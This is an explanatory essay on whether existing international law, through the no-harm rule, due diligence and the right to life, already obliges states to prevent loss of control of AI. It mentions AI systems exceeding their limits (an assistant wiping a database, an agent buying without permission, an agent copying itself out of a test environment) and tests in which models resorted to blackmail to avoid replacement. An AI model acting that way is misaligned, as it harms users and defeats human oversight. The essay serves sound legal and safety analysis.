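# Does general international law already cover the risk of losing control of AI?

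## What the disagreement is about

In discussions of AI safety, loss of control means that one or more AI systems act outside human control and people cannot readily regain it. The loss can range from a contained incident to something permanent and worldwide. International law is the set of rules that bind states in their dealings with one another. Most of it predates modern AI and does not mention it. Some international lawyers still argue that it already obliges states to guard against loss of control, and that creating a new legal category for it would do damage. Others argue that the existing rules leave a gap that only new law can fill.

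The dispute has become more pressing with the spread of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The international lawyer Tsvetelina van Benthem opens *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect state sovereignty* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) with several recent incidents in which agents broke into outside computer systems, and asks whether unintended harm can violate another state's sovereignty. The legal scholar Chesterman argues in *They can book trips and manage work projects* (2026) that the law can deal with many of an agent's mistakes, and that the harder questions arise when delegation turns into loss of control.

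### Loss of control and its degrees

Definitions of loss of control vary, which matters to lawyers because a duty to prevent something must be reasonably clear about what that thing is. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, confines the term to severe cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. In one incident, a coding assistant wiped a company's production database after its user had told it to change nothing. This counts as loss of control on a broad reading of the European code, but plainly not under the report's definition, since people regained control with little trouble.

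Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception and related behaviour, sets out a scale of three degrees of loss of control in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025). For the playbook, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four leading definitions, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough for an estimate of economic damage. They based the scale on each scenario's severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun).

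The mildest category is Deviation, which causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain. Examples are the wiped database and a purchase that OpenAI's agent Operator made without asking, when its user had only wanted to find the cheapest option. Deviation covers damage up to about $1.4 billion. This is the inflation-adjusted value of the $1 billion threshold that the US Department of Homeland Security used in a 2011 risk assessment to classify a cyberattack on data as a national-level event. The next category is Bounded loss of control, where the damage is great and containment is difficult but possible. It includes eight of the 12 scenarios. In one, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, hospitals and ports slow drastically, and people eventually take the machines offline while the system resists. The remaining four scenarios are Strict loss of control,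 which is permanent and maximally severe, and all four end in human extinction.

Stix and colleagues present these boundaries as approximate, and there are reasons to treat them that way. The lower threshold is an American measure of American losses. The method also uses the same dollar estimate for both severity and persistence, so it cannot identify an outcome that is permanent but not lethal. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, describes one such possibility, in which people survive but never regain control and remain marginalised indefinitely.

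Stix and colleagues would also reserve the term "loss of control" for the two upper degrees. For legal purposes it is better to consider Deviation too, because duties of prevention tend to depend on what a state could foresee, and a run of small incidents can lead a state to foresee a large one. The playbook itself acknowledges that some deviations may be early warnings. Apollo Research adds that different legal obligations suit different degrees. Compensation, for example, is a sensible remedy for a lost database but not for extinction, which would leave nobody to pay or receive it.

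Loss of control differs from deliberate misuse because no human is directing the system. When a criminal uses a model to break into a bank, the criminal is directing it, and the law can pursue that person. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) accordingly separates malicious use, such as cyberattacks or help with building weapons, from malfunctions, which include the loss of human control. The two overlap when a person causes a loss of control on purpose, since that person is to blame for starting it but nobody controls the system afterwards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that somebody might instruct a system to undermine control, out of malice or because they believe humans should have less of it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also counts the deliberate release of highly autonomous systems as a possible route to loss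 of control.

People can also lose control of an AI system that is not working against them. Gruetzemacher distinguishes adversarial cases, in which a system works to undermine human control, from accidental ones, in which, for example, many systems interact faster than anyone can supervise them.

### How international law binds states

There is no world legislature to pass a law on AI, so any international rules that cover it come mainly from treaties, custom and general principles of law. The Statute of the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, lists these sources.

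A treaty is a written agreement that binds only the states that join it. The Council of Europe adopted the first binding treaty on AI in 2024, but Druzin, Boute and Ramsden observe in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) that it does not specifically address the danger AI might pose to human existence.

Customary international law arises from a general practice that states accept as law, rather than from a founding text. Lawyers call this acceptance *opinio juris*, the belief that the law requires or permits the practice. For centuries before a worldwide treaty required it, states spared one another's envoys from arrest and regarded this as a matter of right. If they had considered it mere courtesy, it would not have become customary law. General principles are broader propositions, many of them common to national legal systems, such as the duty to act in good faith.

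Custom and general principles make up most of general international law, the rules that bind all states whatever treaties they have joined. Much of the argument about AI depends on them because a government whose companies build the most powerful models can decline to sign an AI treaty but cannot so easily opt out of custom. Much of what governments have agreed about AI so far is not legally binding, including UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and the principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. These documents only set out expectations.

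Lawyers also distinguish primary duties from the rules on responsibility for breaching them. Primary duties govern conduct. For instance, a state must not use force against another, and under the no-harm rule it must take care that activities under its jurisdiction or control do not cause significant harm to other states. The rules on responsibility determine what follows from a breach. They apply only if the conduct is also attributable to a state, meaning that the law treats it as the state's own act. A responsible state must stop the wrongful conduct and repair the damage, and it may have to give assurances that it will not repeat the conduct.

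Attribution is an obvious obstacle with AI. *Governing AI Agents Globally*, a Just Security essay from the non-profit Partnership on AI, accepts that the actions of AI agents are not directly attributable to a state. A duty of prevention can avoid this problem, because the conduct at issue is then the government's own failure to legislate, inspect or intervene. The link to the state is much closer when the state itself runs the system. Van Benthem, in EJIL: Talk!, imagines a defensive AI that mounts an operation against another country without the knowledge of the people who deployed it. The difficulty is then whether the primary rule requires intent.

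### What it means for the law to "cover" a risk

Someone who claims that the law covers loss of control may mean only that a rule applies to it. A stronger claim is that the rule is specific enough for a government to know what it must do. The strongest claim is that somebody can make the rule work in time to prevent harm that no later remedy could undo. Each of these claims can easily be true without the next.

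Suppose a company in one country trains an agent that copies itself out of a test environment and onto servers in another country, where it disables the software that runs a port. Suppose also that the company's home state has a duty to take appropriate care against serious cross-border harm. That duty applies, but "appropriate care" does not specify whether the state must license the company, inspect its test environment or limit the computing power it can buy, and competent governments might disagree on each of these. The duty also does not help the injured state in time, because that state learns of the agent only when the port stops. It can protest, and it can sue if the other state has accepted a court's jurisdiction, but a judgment could take years, and the agent could make new copies of itself in hours.

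A loose standard can work when courts define it case by case, as national courts have done with "reasonable care" for generations. But international courts hear far fewer cases, and after a permanent loss of control they would have no chance to apply what they had learned to a later case.

The easiest of these claims to support is that a rule applies. The International Court of Justice held in 1996 that the law of armed conflict extends to nuclear weapons, although much of that law is older than the weapons. The Lieber Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* reports a prevailing consensus among states that existing international law governs military AI throughout its life cycle. This is good evidence that old law applies to new technology. But it concerns armed forces, and a government can sincerely agree that the law applies without a settled view of what it requires of a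 state whose private companies train advanced models.

### The positions

The sufficiency view holds that existing international law, properly interpreted, covers loss-of-control risk and that states need no new legal category. Just Security's *AI Governance in the Age of Uncertainty* supports the first part of this view. It argues that international law is technology neutral and that most of its rules are flexible enough to cover new developments through evolutionary interpretation, which means reading a treaty's terms by their present meaning. The essay is more cautious than the strongest version of the view, because it leaves open whether the existing framework has gaps and recommends that states find out before deciding on a treaty. Druzin and colleagues go further. They treat the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious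 or irreversible harm, as a general principle of law. They argue that this principle, combined with the human right to life, obliges states to regulate AI's extinction risk now, even though nobody can say how probable extinction is.

The other half of the sufficiency view is that a new legal category would do damage. Treaties take years, and Just Security's essay on AI governance warns that states seeking consensus might weaken standards that already bind them. A treaty would also need a definition of loss of control, and the wide difference between the European code's definition and the International AI Safety Report's suggests that negotiators could easily settle on the wrong one. A separate body of AI law might then diverge from the rest of international law, a problem known as fragmentation. One can accept either half of the sufficiency view without the other, for example by thinking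 existing law inadequate but still fearing a bad treaty.

On the gap view, existing international law lacks adequate rules for loss-of-control risk, and new law is needed. Its supporters propose different remedies. Villalobos and Maas (2024), in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, favour a framework convention on AI with a wide scope and specific obligations on matters where states already converge. They call it imperfect but possibly the most tractable option. *International Agreements on AI Safety* recommends a conditional AI safety treaty. An essay on the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog argues that states need a treaty-based body with authority to harmonise AI safety standards and monitor compliance, just as they created the International Atomic Energy Agency when nuclear technology outran national regulation. Supporters of these proposals can accept that some existing rule applies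 but object that it is too vague to guide a government, or that no institution could act on it soon enough.

A middle position is that existing law is binding but must be made more specific. Just Security's essay on agents says that international law "arguably" obliges states to exercise care when they allow AI agents to be developed and deployed on their territory, and that this duty covers malfunction as well as misuse. It asks governments and companies to put the duty into practice through measures such as rigorous testing before and after release, systems to detect failures, and human oversight of high-stakes decisions. The essay acknowledges that state responsibility usually arises for foreseeable harm, that an agent's behaviour may not be foreseeable, and that no central authority enforces the rules. The policy brief behind the essay, Partnership on AI's *AI Agents & Global Governance*,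 also identifies unclear liability and conflicting national frameworks as gaps.

People who hold this middle position can still disagree about whether a new instrument is needed. States and courts might supply the detail through interpretation. Codification might also supply it, by putting into writing rules that already exist in practice or are emerging from it. This would produce a new text without creating a new legal category.

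## The case from the duty to prevent cross-border harm

The argument that existing law covers loss of control relies mainly on the no-harm rule, the customary duty to prevent significant harm to other states. The rule applies to dangerous activities in general, whether a ministry or a private company carries them out, and even a small chance of disaster triggers it. The law judges a state's efforts to prevent harm by a standard of care called due diligence. Advanced AI development carries at least a small chance of disaster, so a state that hosts AI developers must already exercise due diligence to stop them from losing control of their systems.

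The main judicial authorities for this argument are two cases about pollution and one about a minefield, so its strength depends largely on how far their reasoning extends to AI.

### Trail Smelter, Corfu Channel and Pulp Mills

In the early twentieth century a Canadian company smelted lead and zinc at Trail, British Columbia, about seven miles from the American border. Sulphur dioxide from the smelter drifted down the Columbia River valley and caused damage in Washington State. In 1935 the two governments agreed to send the dispute to three arbitrators, and Canada agreed to pay $350,000 for damage done before 1932. In 1938 the arbitrators awarded a further $78,000 for the years 1932 to 1937, according to InforMEA, a database of environmental law.

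The arbitrators' final decision, in 1941, dealt with future harm. UNRIAA's *Trail smelter case (United States, Canada)*, from the UN's collection of arbitral awards, records their ruling that no state may use its territory, or permit its use, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state. The rule applied only if the case was of serious consequence and the evidence of injury was clear and convincing. Canada therefore had a duty to see that the smelter complied with it. After a trial period in which scientists tracked the gas with balloons and aircraft, the arbitrators ordered a permanent system of control over the smelter's operations, with automatic sulphur dioxide recorders. This is an encouraging precedent for anyone who wants states to supervise AI companies, because an international tribunal imposed detailed technical controls on a private business to prevent future harm.

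The Trail Smelter award is weaker as a general authority. Canada had accepted responsibility for the damage by treaty before the arbitrators met. The arbitrators could find no earlier international decision on air pollution, so they drew on US Supreme Court rulings in disputes between American states. They were also dealing with damage that had already happened and would probably recur, which is easier to prohibit than damage that may never occur. Still, they treated as settled law the principle that a state must protect other states from injurious acts by individuals within its jurisdiction, and Canada did not contest that principle.

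In October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in the Corfu Channel, in Albanian waters that the British navy had swept and believed to be safe. Forty-five officers and sailors died. Britain alleged that two Yugoslav warships had laid the mines with Albania's connivance, but in *The Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949), the International Court of Justice found this unproved and the minelayers unknown. It still held Albania responsible for the explosions, by 11 votes to 5, because Albania must have known about the minefield and had warned nobody. The Court said that no state may knowingly let others use its territory for "acts contrary to the rights" of other countries.

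In deciding whether Albania knew of the mines, the judges refused to presume that a state knows of everything that happens on its territory. But because an injured state usually cannot investigate inside another state's borders, they allowed it to rely more freely on circumstantial evidence. Albania had watched the channel so closely that its forces had fired on passing ships. The Court's experts ran a small, blacked-out motor ship past the coast on a moonless night, and observers at a lookout point both saw and heard it. Laying the mines would have taken at least two hours, at times within about 500 metres of the shore. The Institute for International Law and Justice's *Summary of Relevant Aspects of Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (2016) adds that two hours passed between a lookout's report of the British ships and the first explosion, enough time to warn them.

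A state injured by a runaway AI agent could face much the same problem as Britain, because the best evidence would probably be in a foreign company's logs. It too might have to show what the other government must have known.

The most recent of the three cases, *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010), concerned two pulp mills planned on the Uruguayan bank of the river that separates the two countries. Only one was built. Argentina complained to the International Court of Justice that Uruguay had breached a 1975 treaty on the river. The Court found that Uruguay had breached its procedural duties to notify and consult, but not its duties to protect the river from pollution.

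The judgment matters to the argument about AI because of what the Court said about custom. The international lawyers Coco and Dias (2024), in *'Handle with Care'*, quote its description of prevention as a customary rule that "has its origins in the due diligence" required of a state in its territory. They also cite the judgment for a duty to carry out, not merely attempt, an environmental impact assessment. Maljean-Dubois and Richard (2017), in *The International Court of Justice's Judgement of 20 April 2010*, welcome the judgment's clarification of due diligence and impact assessments. However, the American Society of International Law (ASIL) points out that the decision relies mostly on the 1975 treaty. The Court's remarks on custom are good evidence that a general duty of prevention exists, but the Court did not have to work out what that duty would require of two states with no such treaty.

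### Two duties that are easy to confuse

Coco and Dias distinguish the obligation in Trail Smelter from the one in Corfu Channel, and this distinction is useful for AI. Lawyers often cite the two cases for a single obligation. For example, *The Obligation Within the Obligation* (Okwori, 2026) traces one duty to prevent cross-border harm through both.

The Corfu Channel duty concerns acts contrary to another state's rights. If an agent running in one country breaks into a ministry's network in another and reads confidential files without damaging anything, the intrusion may violate the second country's sovereignty even though it causes no significant harm. The no-harm rule concerns the harm itself, even if it results from a lawful activity. If a licensed trading agent malfunctions and brings down a neighbouring country's electricity market, the damage is significant even though nobody set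 out to violate that country's rights.

The no-harm rule fits most loss of control better than the Corfu Channel duty does. It avoids the question of whether software can commit an "act contrary to the rights" of a state, because the relevant activity is the company's training or use of the system. It also applies earlier. The Corfu Channel duty arises only when a state knows, or should know, that such an act is coming from its territory, and by the time a government learns that an agent has escaped, it may be too late to do much about it. Under the no-harm rule, as Coco and Dias read it, the existence of a risk can be enough to trigger the duty.

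Coco and Dias also try to make the knowledge requirement easier to meet. They argue that it is well documented that AI systems can fail in situations they were not trained for, so a state should know that such uses may cause harm. In their example, a state lets its companies use facial recognition on ethnic groups abroad whom the software was never trained to recognise. The example works because the defect is specific and can be checked for. The general argument is too broad, because every machine-learning system can fail. If awareness of that fact counted as knowledge of each later failure, the word "knowingly" would exclude very little. The Court in 1949 would not infer knowledge from control of territory alone, and it would probably require something more specific than awareness that AI can fail.

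### What the 2001 articles require

*Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001) gives the most detailed account of the duty. It was written by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts who codify and develop international law. The central provision requires the state where a hazardous activity takes place to take "all appropriate measures" to prevent significant cross-border harm, or at least to minimise the risk.

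The duty to prevent cross-border harm is an obligation of conduct, which means that a state must make adequate efforts but need not guarantee a result. A state that has taken proper care does not breach the duty if an accident happens anyway. This idea predates the Trail Smelter arbitration, in which the arbitrators cited a Swiss dispute over a shooting range near the border between two cantons. One canton wanted the other to remove all danger from the range, and the Swiss court said this went too far.

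The more dangerous an activity is, the more care a state must take. The International Law Commission describes the standard as the care expected of "a good Government", with laws and an administration that can control and monitor the activity. It expects more of a state with a developed economy and strong institutions than of a poor one. For what it calls ultrahazardous activities, where disaster is unlikely but would be grave, it expects much greater care in designing policy and more vigour in enforcing it. The standard also changes with time, so a state must keep up with technological and scientific developments. These expectations are especially demanding for the countries with leading AI developers, which tend to be rich and have plenty of technical expertise.

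A government could not excuse itself by saying that its laws gave it no power over AI companies. The Commission cites the arbitration over the Alabama, a warship built in Britain for the Confederacy during the American Civil War. Britain proposed defining due diligence as the care that governments ordinarily use in their domestic affairs. The arbitrators objected that this definition overlooked a neutral state's duty to amend its laws when they were insufficient.

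The articles also oblige a state to require its prior authorisation for any activity that carries the relevant risk, and to base its decision on an assessment of possible harm abroad. Activities already under way need authorisation too, as do major changes to an activity. One of the Commission's examples of a major change is the large-scale use of new technology. For AI, this would seem to mean a licence for the most dangerous development work, and perhaps a new decision when a company lets an existing model run code unsupervised.

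That would be a demanding result, and there is some doubt about how much is already law. Pemmaraju, who was the Commission's special rapporteur on the subject, reports in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2023) that the UN General Assembly "took note" of the articles. The United Nations' page *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*, last updated in 2015, lists no treaty based on them. The articles therefore bind states only where they match customary international law. The case for this is strongest for the basic duty of prevention, which the International Court of Justice confirmed in 1996 is part of international law, at least for environmental harm. The case is weaker for the licensing scheme. The articles also cover only harm that arises through an activity's physical consequences, which makes them difficult to apply to software.

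Coco and Dias and the International Law Commission also disagree about when a state breaks the rule. Coco and Dias think a state breaks it only when harm has occurred and the state has failed to compensate for it, so a government that acted recklessly but caused no harm would not have broken it. Under the Commission's more preventive view, a state likely to suffer harm can demand beforehand that the other state comply with its duties. The argument that the no-harm rule covers loss of control needs something like the Commission's view, because a duty to compensate would be of little use after a permanent, worldwide loss of control.

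### Unlikely disasters

The 2001 articles define the risk of significant cross-border harm to include both a high probability of significant harm and "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm". The risk therefore depends on the combined effect of probability and magnitude. This answers sceptics who may object that a catastrophic loss of control of AI is too improbable for the law to address. To be "significant", harm must be more than detectable, but it need not be serious or substantial.

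Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a company sells a customer-service agent with a 50 per cent chance each year of malfunctioning and causing $20 million of damage in a neighbouring country. The expected damage (the probability multiplied by the loss) is $10 million a year. Another company is training a far more capable agent, which has only a one in 10,000 chance each year of escaping and disabling infrastructure across several countries, but would cause $1 trillion of damage if it did. The expected damage is $100 million a year, ten times as much, even though the disaster will probably not happen in anybody's lifetime.

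Both activities would plausibly fall within the definition. An activity with a one in 10,000 chance each year of causing $20 million in damage would probably fall outside it, because the International Law Commission excludes activities with a very low probability of merely significant harm. The expected cost of that activity is $2,000 a year.

On the same numbers, a more dangerous system justifies more care. Suppose an inspection programme would cost $20 million a year and halve the probability of an accident. It would avoid $5 million of expected damage from the customer-service agent, which makes it hard to justify, but $50 million from the more capable one. The Commission did not propose a formula, and a court would not just multiply probability by damage. A court might well give more weight to irreversible harm than this calculation does, since there is no sensible dollar value for human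 extinction. The Commission preferred prevention partly because compensation often cannot restore what existed before an accident.

The obvious weakness is that nobody knows the probability. If the chance of the trillion-dollar disaster were one in 100,000, the two agents would have the same expected cost, but at one in ten million the disaster's expected cost would be only $100,000 a year. Informed people disagree about AI by margins at least this large. However, the articles do not require certainty. The International Law Commission notes that prevention can involve "abundant caution" against serious or irreversible damage even without full scientific certainty. Uncertainty about the probability therefore does not remove the duty, but it leaves governments a good deal of room to argue about how much they must do.

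Foreseeability is a harder problem because AI agents can behave in ways that surprise their own developers, and the Commission accepts that a state does not bear the risk of unforeseeable consequences. But it judges risk objectively, by what a properly informed observer knew or ought to have known, even if the people running the activity underestimated the danger or were unaware of it. States also have a continuing duty to identify dangerous activities.

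Much then depends on how specific the foresight must be. A dam inspector can foresee that a neglected dam may burst without being able to predict where the first crack will appear. If the law requires only this general kind of foresight, some forms of loss of control are already foreseeable. Just Security's essay on AI agents refers to tests in which Anthropic found that several models resorted to blackmail or leaked information to avoid being replaced or to achieve their goals. A government that has read such findings can hardly claim that no one could have foreseen an agent resisting human control, though it could make that claim more convincingly about an entirely new route to disaster.

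### Private companies and attribution

Private companies build most of the leading AI models, but a state can breach the no-harm rule even if their conduct is not attributed to it, because the breach is the government's own failure to take care. The International Law Commission explains that when private businesses carry out a hazardous activity, the state must establish a suitable regulatory framework and apply it, but does not have to be involved in running the activity.

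In the precedents, states were responsible for harm that they were not shown to have caused themselves. Canada was responsible for the damage from the smelter at Trail, although a private company owned it. Albania was responsible for the explosions in the Corfu Channel, although nobody could prove who had laid the mines. The Commission's own example is the Swiss company Sandoz's pollution of the Rhine in 1986. The Swiss government acknowledged responsibility for a lack of due diligence, because it had not regulated its pharmaceutical industry well enough to prevent the accident. This is perhaps the closest parallel for AI, since the failure was in regulating a technically complex private industry.

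Applying the no-harm rule therefore does not require deciding whether an AI system is a legal person or "intended" anything. Under the rule, an escaped agent is a source of danger, as the fumes were.

The same reasoning limits what an injured state can claim. A government that had set up a sensible regulatory system and enforced it properly would have done its duty, even if one of its companies lost control of an agent and caused enormous damage abroad. In Trail Smelter, the arbitrators stated more broadly that Canada was responsible "for the conduct of the Trail Smelter" itself, but Canada had already agreed to pay for past damage.

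AI also makes it harder to determine which state owes the duty. A company might have its headquarters in one country and run its agents on servers in another. The 2001 articles give priority to the state on whose territory the activity takes place, but they also cover activities under a state's jurisdiction or control elsewhere. Where several states have jurisdiction, each must comply, and they must act jointly when appropriate. Both countries might therefore owe a duty, for example to supervise the company's testing and ensure that someone can shut down its machines.

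### What due diligence might mean for AI

Coco and Dias have gone furthest in turning the general standard into a list of measures. They completed their chapter in July 2021, before the spread of today's AI agents, and wrote it for a handbook on warfare, so many of their examples are weapons. They offer the list as a guide to what states may have to do and do not claim that customary law requires every item.

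They first call for impact assessment throughout a system's life. Impartial experts from varied backgrounds would examine the training data, the system's accuracy, its behaviour in unexpected circumstances and the harm that third parties might cause with it. The assessment would include repeated testing. The results should lead to technical safeguards, such as a mechanism that switches the system off after a set time or when a critical safety feature deteriorates, and another that lets a human operator take over.

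Oversight would continue after deployment, with people involved in the system's decisions to a degree that depends on the likelihood and seriousness of harm. Coco and Dias acknowledge that people tend to trust a machine's output too readily and may lack the time or expertise to correct it. They therefore judge oversight by whether the person in charge actually reduces the risk. They also want states to legislate before authorising potentially harmful AI, require independent audits, and provide for investigations and remedies when something goes wrong. Other measures include research into AI's dangers, training for operators and cooperation with other states.

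Most of these proposals carry over well to civilian AI, and several resemble what the International Law Commission expects for any hazardous industry. One exception, now dated, is Coco and Dias's suggestion that states avoid using machine-learning systems whose decisions nobody can explain, and perhaps go back to symbolic algorithms, which follow rules that programmers can read and verify. Applied to today's leading models, that would come close to a ban, and states seem unlikely to have already accepted one as customary law. The safeguards are also mostly designed for systems that malfunction without resisting correction. A cut-off switch is less reliable against an agent that can copy itself to another machine or has some reason to keep the switch from working.

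A more recent essay in Just Security deals with agents directly. It describes an arguable duty of care that protects private companies and individuals abroad as well as their governments. One danger it mentions is that an agent could create a security flaw by making a mistake while writing code. Its recommendations include limiting an agent's affordances, meaning what its design allows it to do. This is a useful addition to the 2021 list because a person may be too slow to stop an agent from buying computing power or copying files to an outside server, but a developer can withhold those abilities from the start.

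Okwori argues that the most important step in preventing cross-border cyber harm is a duty to monitor networks and infrastructure. The essay is about cyberattacks, not AI, and Okwori acknowledges that some states still regard due diligence in cyberspace as voluntary. But a duty to monitor would address a weakness in the Corfu Channel duty, which is that a government can remain ignorant by not looking. For AI agents, it might mean requiring developers and data centres to detect agents that act outside their instructions and report them promptly. Monitoring broad enough to find such agents could easily expose the private communications of ordinary users, a risk Okwori recognises in the cyber context.

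## The case from interpreting existing treaties and the right to life

Governments also have duties under treaties they joined long before modern AI existed. Few of those treaties mention AI, so their relevance depends on how lawyers interpret them. The most developed argument of this kind, from Druzin and colleagues, relies on the human right to life.

### Reading an old treaty

The 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* contains the standard rules for interpreting treaties. Under Article 31, an interpreter must read a treaty in good faith, giving its terms their ordinary meaning in context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. The interpreter must also consider any later agreement between the parties about what the treaty means, and any later practice that shows such an agreement. Article 31(3)(c) adds "any relevant rules of international law applicable in the relations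 between the parties".

That last provision allows a rule from one area of law to influence how a treaty in another is interpreted. For example, a court could read a human rights treaty in light of a principle that developed in environmental law. But the outside rule must already be law between the parties, so a non-binding declaration on AI ethics would not qualify. The interpreter takes the rule into account but cannot substitute it for the treaty's terms.

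Evolutionary interpretation deals with words whose meaning has changed since the treaty was drafted. An important authority is the International Court of Justice's judgment in *Navigational and Related Rights* (2009). An 1858 treaty gave Nicaragua sovereignty over the San Juan River and gave Costa Rica a perpetual right to navigate part of it "con objetos de comercio". Nicaragua argued that this covered only boats carrying goods for sale. It also argued that even if the phrase meant "for the purposes of commerce", commerce in 1858 meant trade in goods, and nobody was taking tourists along the river then.

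The judges agreed that a court must look for what the parties jointly intended when they made the treaty, but reasoned that parties sometimes intend a word's meaning to develop. A court should generally presume this when the parties used a generic term, knowing that its meaning was likely to change, in a treaty meant to last for a very long time. Because "commerce" was a generic term and the 1858 treaty had no end date, the Court applied the word's present meaning, which allowed Costa Rican operators to carry paying tourists.

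Costa Rica argued that "commerce" included almost any contact between people, and even journeys by officials providing health care, education and security. The Court rejected this reading because it would have excluded hardly any use of the river, so the right did not cover police boats. But the judges inferred an unwritten right for people living on the Costa Rican bank to use the river for needs such as school and medical care. They thought the two governments could not have meant to cut these villagers off when they drew the border along the bank. In some earlier cases, including one about an 1890 agreement on a border in southern Africa, the Court had kept to a term's original meaning.

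Human rights treaties easily meet the conditions for evolutionary interpretation, because "life" is a very generic term and states intended these treaties to last. Courts were already using the method in this field. *Case Concerning the Dispute Regarding Navigational and Related Rights* (2011), a commentary on the river judgment, associates the method particularly with the European Convention on Human Rights and describes it as less evident in general international law.

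### Old rules and new technology

A new technology often leaves the meaning of a treaty's words unchanged. If an AI system kills somebody, that person has lost their life in the sense the drafters had in mind, even though the cause is new. Lawyers call rules that apply in this way technology neutral. Just Security's essay on AI governance describes international law as technology neutral, although it accepts that some rules concern particular technologies, such as radio broadcasting.

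The essay relies on the International Court of Justice's (1996) advisory opinion on nuclear weapons. The Court noted that the UN Charter's provisions on the use of force do not refer to specific weapons, and concluded that they apply whatever weapon a state uses. It also held that the law of armed conflict covers all weapons, including "those of the future", even though diplomats had left nuclear weapons aside when they negotiated its main modern treaties. No state had told the Court otherwise, and Russia, Britain and the United States had each accepted that that law applied to their nuclear weapons.

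The opinion gives less support for stretching a specific rule. One argument before the International Court of Justice was that nuclear weapons were poisoned weapons, which treaties of 1899, 1907 and 1925 had banned. The 1925 treaty even mentions "analogous" materials and devices. The judges rejected the argument because states had understood these bans to cover weapons whose main or only effect is to poison or asphyxiate. They added that new means of combat had required some specific prohibitions, and that states had usually banned weapons of mass destruction one kind at a time. Hardly anyone disputed that the law of armed conflict applied to nuclear weapons, but the Court called the conclusions to be drawn from this "controversial". Britain, for example, argued that the legality of using a nuclear weapon would depend on the circumstances.

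A broad duty to protect life extends to AI without much difficulty, but detailed rules about another technology probably do not. Even under the broad duty, governments may disagree about whether a particular activity, such as training a more powerful model, is lawful.

### From the right to life to a duty to regulate

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 UN treaty, protects the right to life, as do regional treaties in Europe, the Americas and Africa. Druzin and colleagues think the right is also customary law.

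Their argument begins with the precautionary principle. Its best-known version is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a UN conference in 1992, and concerns "cost-effective measures" to prevent environmental degradation. Druzin and colleagues point out that states have since written precaution into treaties on the climate, the sea, biodiversity, chemicals and food safety. They conclude that it is now a general principle of international law that reaches beyond the environment. They add that it was always partly about people, since the Rio Declaration puts human beings at the centre of its concerns. Scientists disagree about whether AI poses a threat of extinction at all, and they treat this disagreement as a type of uncertainty that precaution is meant to address.

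The right to life prohibits states from taking life arbitrarily. This negative duty applies to the state's own agents, for example in a military AI laboratory, and Druzin and colleagues argue that no research or defence aim could make human extinction proportionate. Private companies have no such duty under international human rights law, but states also have a positive duty to protect people's lives, including from dangers that private companies create. Under the Covenant, the right to life "shall be protected by law". The Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the Covenant, says that this protection includes continuous supervision.

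The positive duty to protect life can apply even when nobody intends the harm. In *Budayeva v. Russia* (2008), a case about deadly mudslides, the European Court of Human Rights held that a natural disaster could trigger the duty. The Human Rights Committee also lists life-threatening diseases and industrial accidents among the threats that states must address. This part of the argument is convincing, because a state that must protect people from mudslides cannot refuse to protect them from an AI system on the ground that nobody is directing it.

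Druzin and colleagues conclude that states must regulate AI that might threaten human existence, whether a ministry or a company is building it. They base the content of this duty on European cases about dangerous activities. A state must keep assessing the risks, regulate matters such as licensing, operation and supervision, and make the people in charge take practical safety measures. After a lesser disaster, if courts still functioned, the state would have to investigate and prosecute those responsible. Designers would bear more responsibility for the result if they went ahead despite being unable to predict what a system would do.

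### Whether precaution is binding law

The article's own footnotes cite much of the authority against the first step. In 1998 the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) said that, at least outside environmental law, the precautionary principle still awaited "authoritative formulation". A WTO panel observed in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a principle of general or customary law. The legal scholar Trouwborst argued in 2007 that, in general international law, the principle applied only to the environment. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw only a "trend" towards making precaution part of customary law. Druzin and colleagues have good evidence that precaution has spread into public health, but extending it to every kind of technological danger is their own interpretation.

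Another disagreement is whether precaution requires a government to act or only permits it to. On the weaker reading, a state that restricted AI could use the principle to defend itself against a trade complaint. In a dispute over asbestos, the WTO accepted that a government setting health policy may rely on a respected minority of scientists. The article takes the stronger reading, and its best support is the 2011 opinion on deep-sea mining. The chamber treated precaution as part of due diligence, so a state that disregarded "plausible indications of potential risks" would breach its duty. That standard fits AI well if other courts are willing to apply it outside the marine environment.

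Druzin and colleagues would go further and make developers prove that a system is safe before they put it on the market. They reason that developers hold most of the relevant information. They acknowledge that this reversal of the burden of proof does not yet have enough international support, and the International Court of Justice declined to adopt it in the Pulp Mills case. This part of the article is better read as a proposal to change the law.

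The International Court of Justice addressed precaution again in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, which the article does not discuss. UNRIC's *Climate*, from the UN's information centre for Western Europe, says the principle applies "in full". ELAW's *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2025), a summary from a network of environmental lawyers, describes it more modestly as a guide to interpreting other rules. The official text that the United Nations published has the heading "Precautionary approach or principle", which does not choose between the two terms. Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict*, from an Australian law firm, says the Court included precautionary measures in due diligence.

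For the argument about AI, it might be enough for precaution to guide how a court reads the existing duty to protect life, much as Article 31(3)(c) allows. Precaution would not then have to be a separate duty. The 2025 opinion makes a precautionary reading easier to defend, but it concerned climate change, for which the scientific evidence is far firmer than for human extinction by AI.

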